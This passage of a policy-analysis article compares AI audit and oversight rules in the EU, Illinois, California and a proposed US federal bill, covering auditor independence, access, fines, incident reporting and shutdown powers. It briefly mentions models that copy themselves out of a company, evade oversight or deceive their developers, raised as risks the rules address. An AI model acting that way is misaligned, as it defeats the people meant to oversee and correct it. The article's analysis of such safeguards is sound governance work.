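The EU code is closer to a checklist. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand, including insiders and outside groups other than states. It must also adopt the listed safeguards or equally effective alternatives. The code treats a model that might copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, and lists sandboxing among its safeguards. It does not require a yearly outside audit, and calls for outside security reviews mainly where a company lacks the expertise to do them itself.

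### Who may audit, and what they may see

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays her and can replace her the following year, much as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reforms there.

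California's new laws fill some of these gaps. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a client during the audit, and members of the public can report misconduct, which could lead to the auditor losing her registration. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm WilmerHale. SB 813 lets recognised auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, calls the scheme voluntary. A developer may still want an audit, because a court could treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sued over harm caused by a model.

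Verifiers would risk more under the federal bill because they would need a licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles a back-check, but verifiers would have less reason to expect one than if checks were assigned at random.

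Another provision would weaken that pressure by barring lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier could lose only its licence and would not have to pay damages for a catastrophe.

The Illinois text entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. The FRONTIER Act adds access to records, staff and systems. This broader access matters because documents alone would not have revealed the open internet connection at Irregular. An Illinois auditor could argue that a proper audit requires a connection test, but a reluctant developer could reply that the law mentions only materials. Neither text sets a minimum assurance level, so two audits that satisfy the same law could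 warrant very different levels of confidence.

Both texts let the developer restrict auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on its premises. The federal bill requires such limits on licensed verifiers to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any limit that materially affected its work.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state also receives a redacted copy, and any access it requests is subject to the same kinds of redaction. Officials might therefore learn that a security weakness exists but not what it is, and would struggle to tell whether the developer had fixed it.

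Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay the government's access to unfavorable findings. Officials could request the full report and its supporting evidence. The published copy would still have redactions, but an official who thought them excessive could ask for a review.

The fines differ far more than the audit terms. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the possible cost of delaying a major release. The federal bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could cost up to $100 million. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

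The European Commission can also examine a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These examinations are not scheduled routinely, so a developer may go years without one, as most American workplaces do between safety inspections.

### Infrastructure and incidents

The American laws cover the assessment of models in much more detail than the machines that run them. The frameworks required by state laws must address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The Illinois text also requires developers to send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. It does not mention the management plane, package servers or firmware. An auditor would examine those systems only if the framework or the standards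 it adopts covered them.

The White House accord addresses containment more directly, listing hacking and unintended access to technical systems among the behaviours companies should monitor. By 31 December, the companies are due to announce a process for controls meant to prevent such access. The accord was signed after the summer's break-ins, which probably explains the emphasis.

The Illinois text has a larger gap in incident reporting. It counts theft of model weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under the theft provision. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under another provision, such as the one on models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise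 catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control.

A narrow definition also limits what regulators can learn. Illinois must publish incident statistics every year from 2029, but those statistics could show zero thefts for a year when several took place.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts he had convened after the break-ins. According to Random Lengths News, the panel recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testing cover training, development and deployment. State standards would fill the main gap in the Illinois approach, under which developers largely write their own.

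CalMatters reports that the panel also proposes that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those lacking independence or expertise. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would fund a public computing service. Unless it were small, the surcharge could discourage developers from buying more auditing than the law required.

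Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. A shorter deadline would not have brought an earlier warning about Hugging Face, because the delay came from not noticing the incident. It could have mattered in Google's case, but only if the definition of an incident covered break-ins that hurt nobody.

The panel proposes requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and letting the state order a shutdown if a company refuses to act. It also proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

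### Objections and replies

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, doubts that testing alone will make companies safer. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat trial supports her view, because honest audits there cut pollution mainly at plants that faced serious penalties.

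The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

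That answers the objection for emergencies but less well for ordinary weaknesses. Suppose a verifier finds that dozens of sandboxes share a password. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned repairs, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. If the verifier judged them inadequate but the danger was not imminent, the bill does not clearly require the developer to improve them. The Under Secretary's regulations could add that requirement, and probably should, since most of the faults an infrastructure audit finds would not pose an imminent danger.

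Bogen and her colleagues also warn of capture, in which companies gain influence over the people meant to check them. The bill addresses this mainly through licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, along with a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Having the state assign verifiers, as the California panel suggests, would address the problem more directly, but the state would still be vulnerable to pressure from an industry it wants to keep.

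The same Center for Democracy and Technology paper warns of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed a 2025 version of California's auditor register, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A supporter of the federal bill replies, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that its spending thresholds exclude smaller innovators. The reply is persuasive on cost. For a company spending $1 billion on AI over three years, a $1 million yearly audit would be about 0.3 percent of that spending. Delay could be a heavier burden, especially if auditors served their largest clients first.

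Rules could also shield some auditors from competition. California exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions. The exemption avoids duplicating the rules of their profession, but it may favour large accounting firms over small technical groups that know more about AI.

A shortage of auditors would make every scheme harder to run. If five very large developers each needed a team of 25, the teams would occupy 125 of the few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues counted. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market to supply more. Demand would probably attract new firms, but competition can also reward cheap and lenient audits. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first licensed one has room for clients. The Illinois text has no similar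 provision, so its audits will be due in 2028 whether or not enough competent auditors exist.

Companies differ on how much of this should be required by law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In the same report, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, doubts that companies will take strong enough measures unless governments step in. The accord's signatories say only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Even if cooperation is voluntary, rivals who meet to agree on standards could face antitrust claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

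Bogen also objects that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. Members of the California panel reply that having auditors trained and accredited to test for catastrophic risk would make it easier to examine other harms later. This is plausible for skills such as designing tests, but auditing for discrimination requires different experts than auditing sandbox security.

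The most immediate dispute is over whether states or the federal government should make the rules. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants one national standard instead of differing state laws. According to Trahan's summary, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, the bill would block new state audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers. If Congress passed it during 2027, Illinois's first compulsory audits might never take place, and developers would instead follow a federal timetable that starts only after the bill becomes law.
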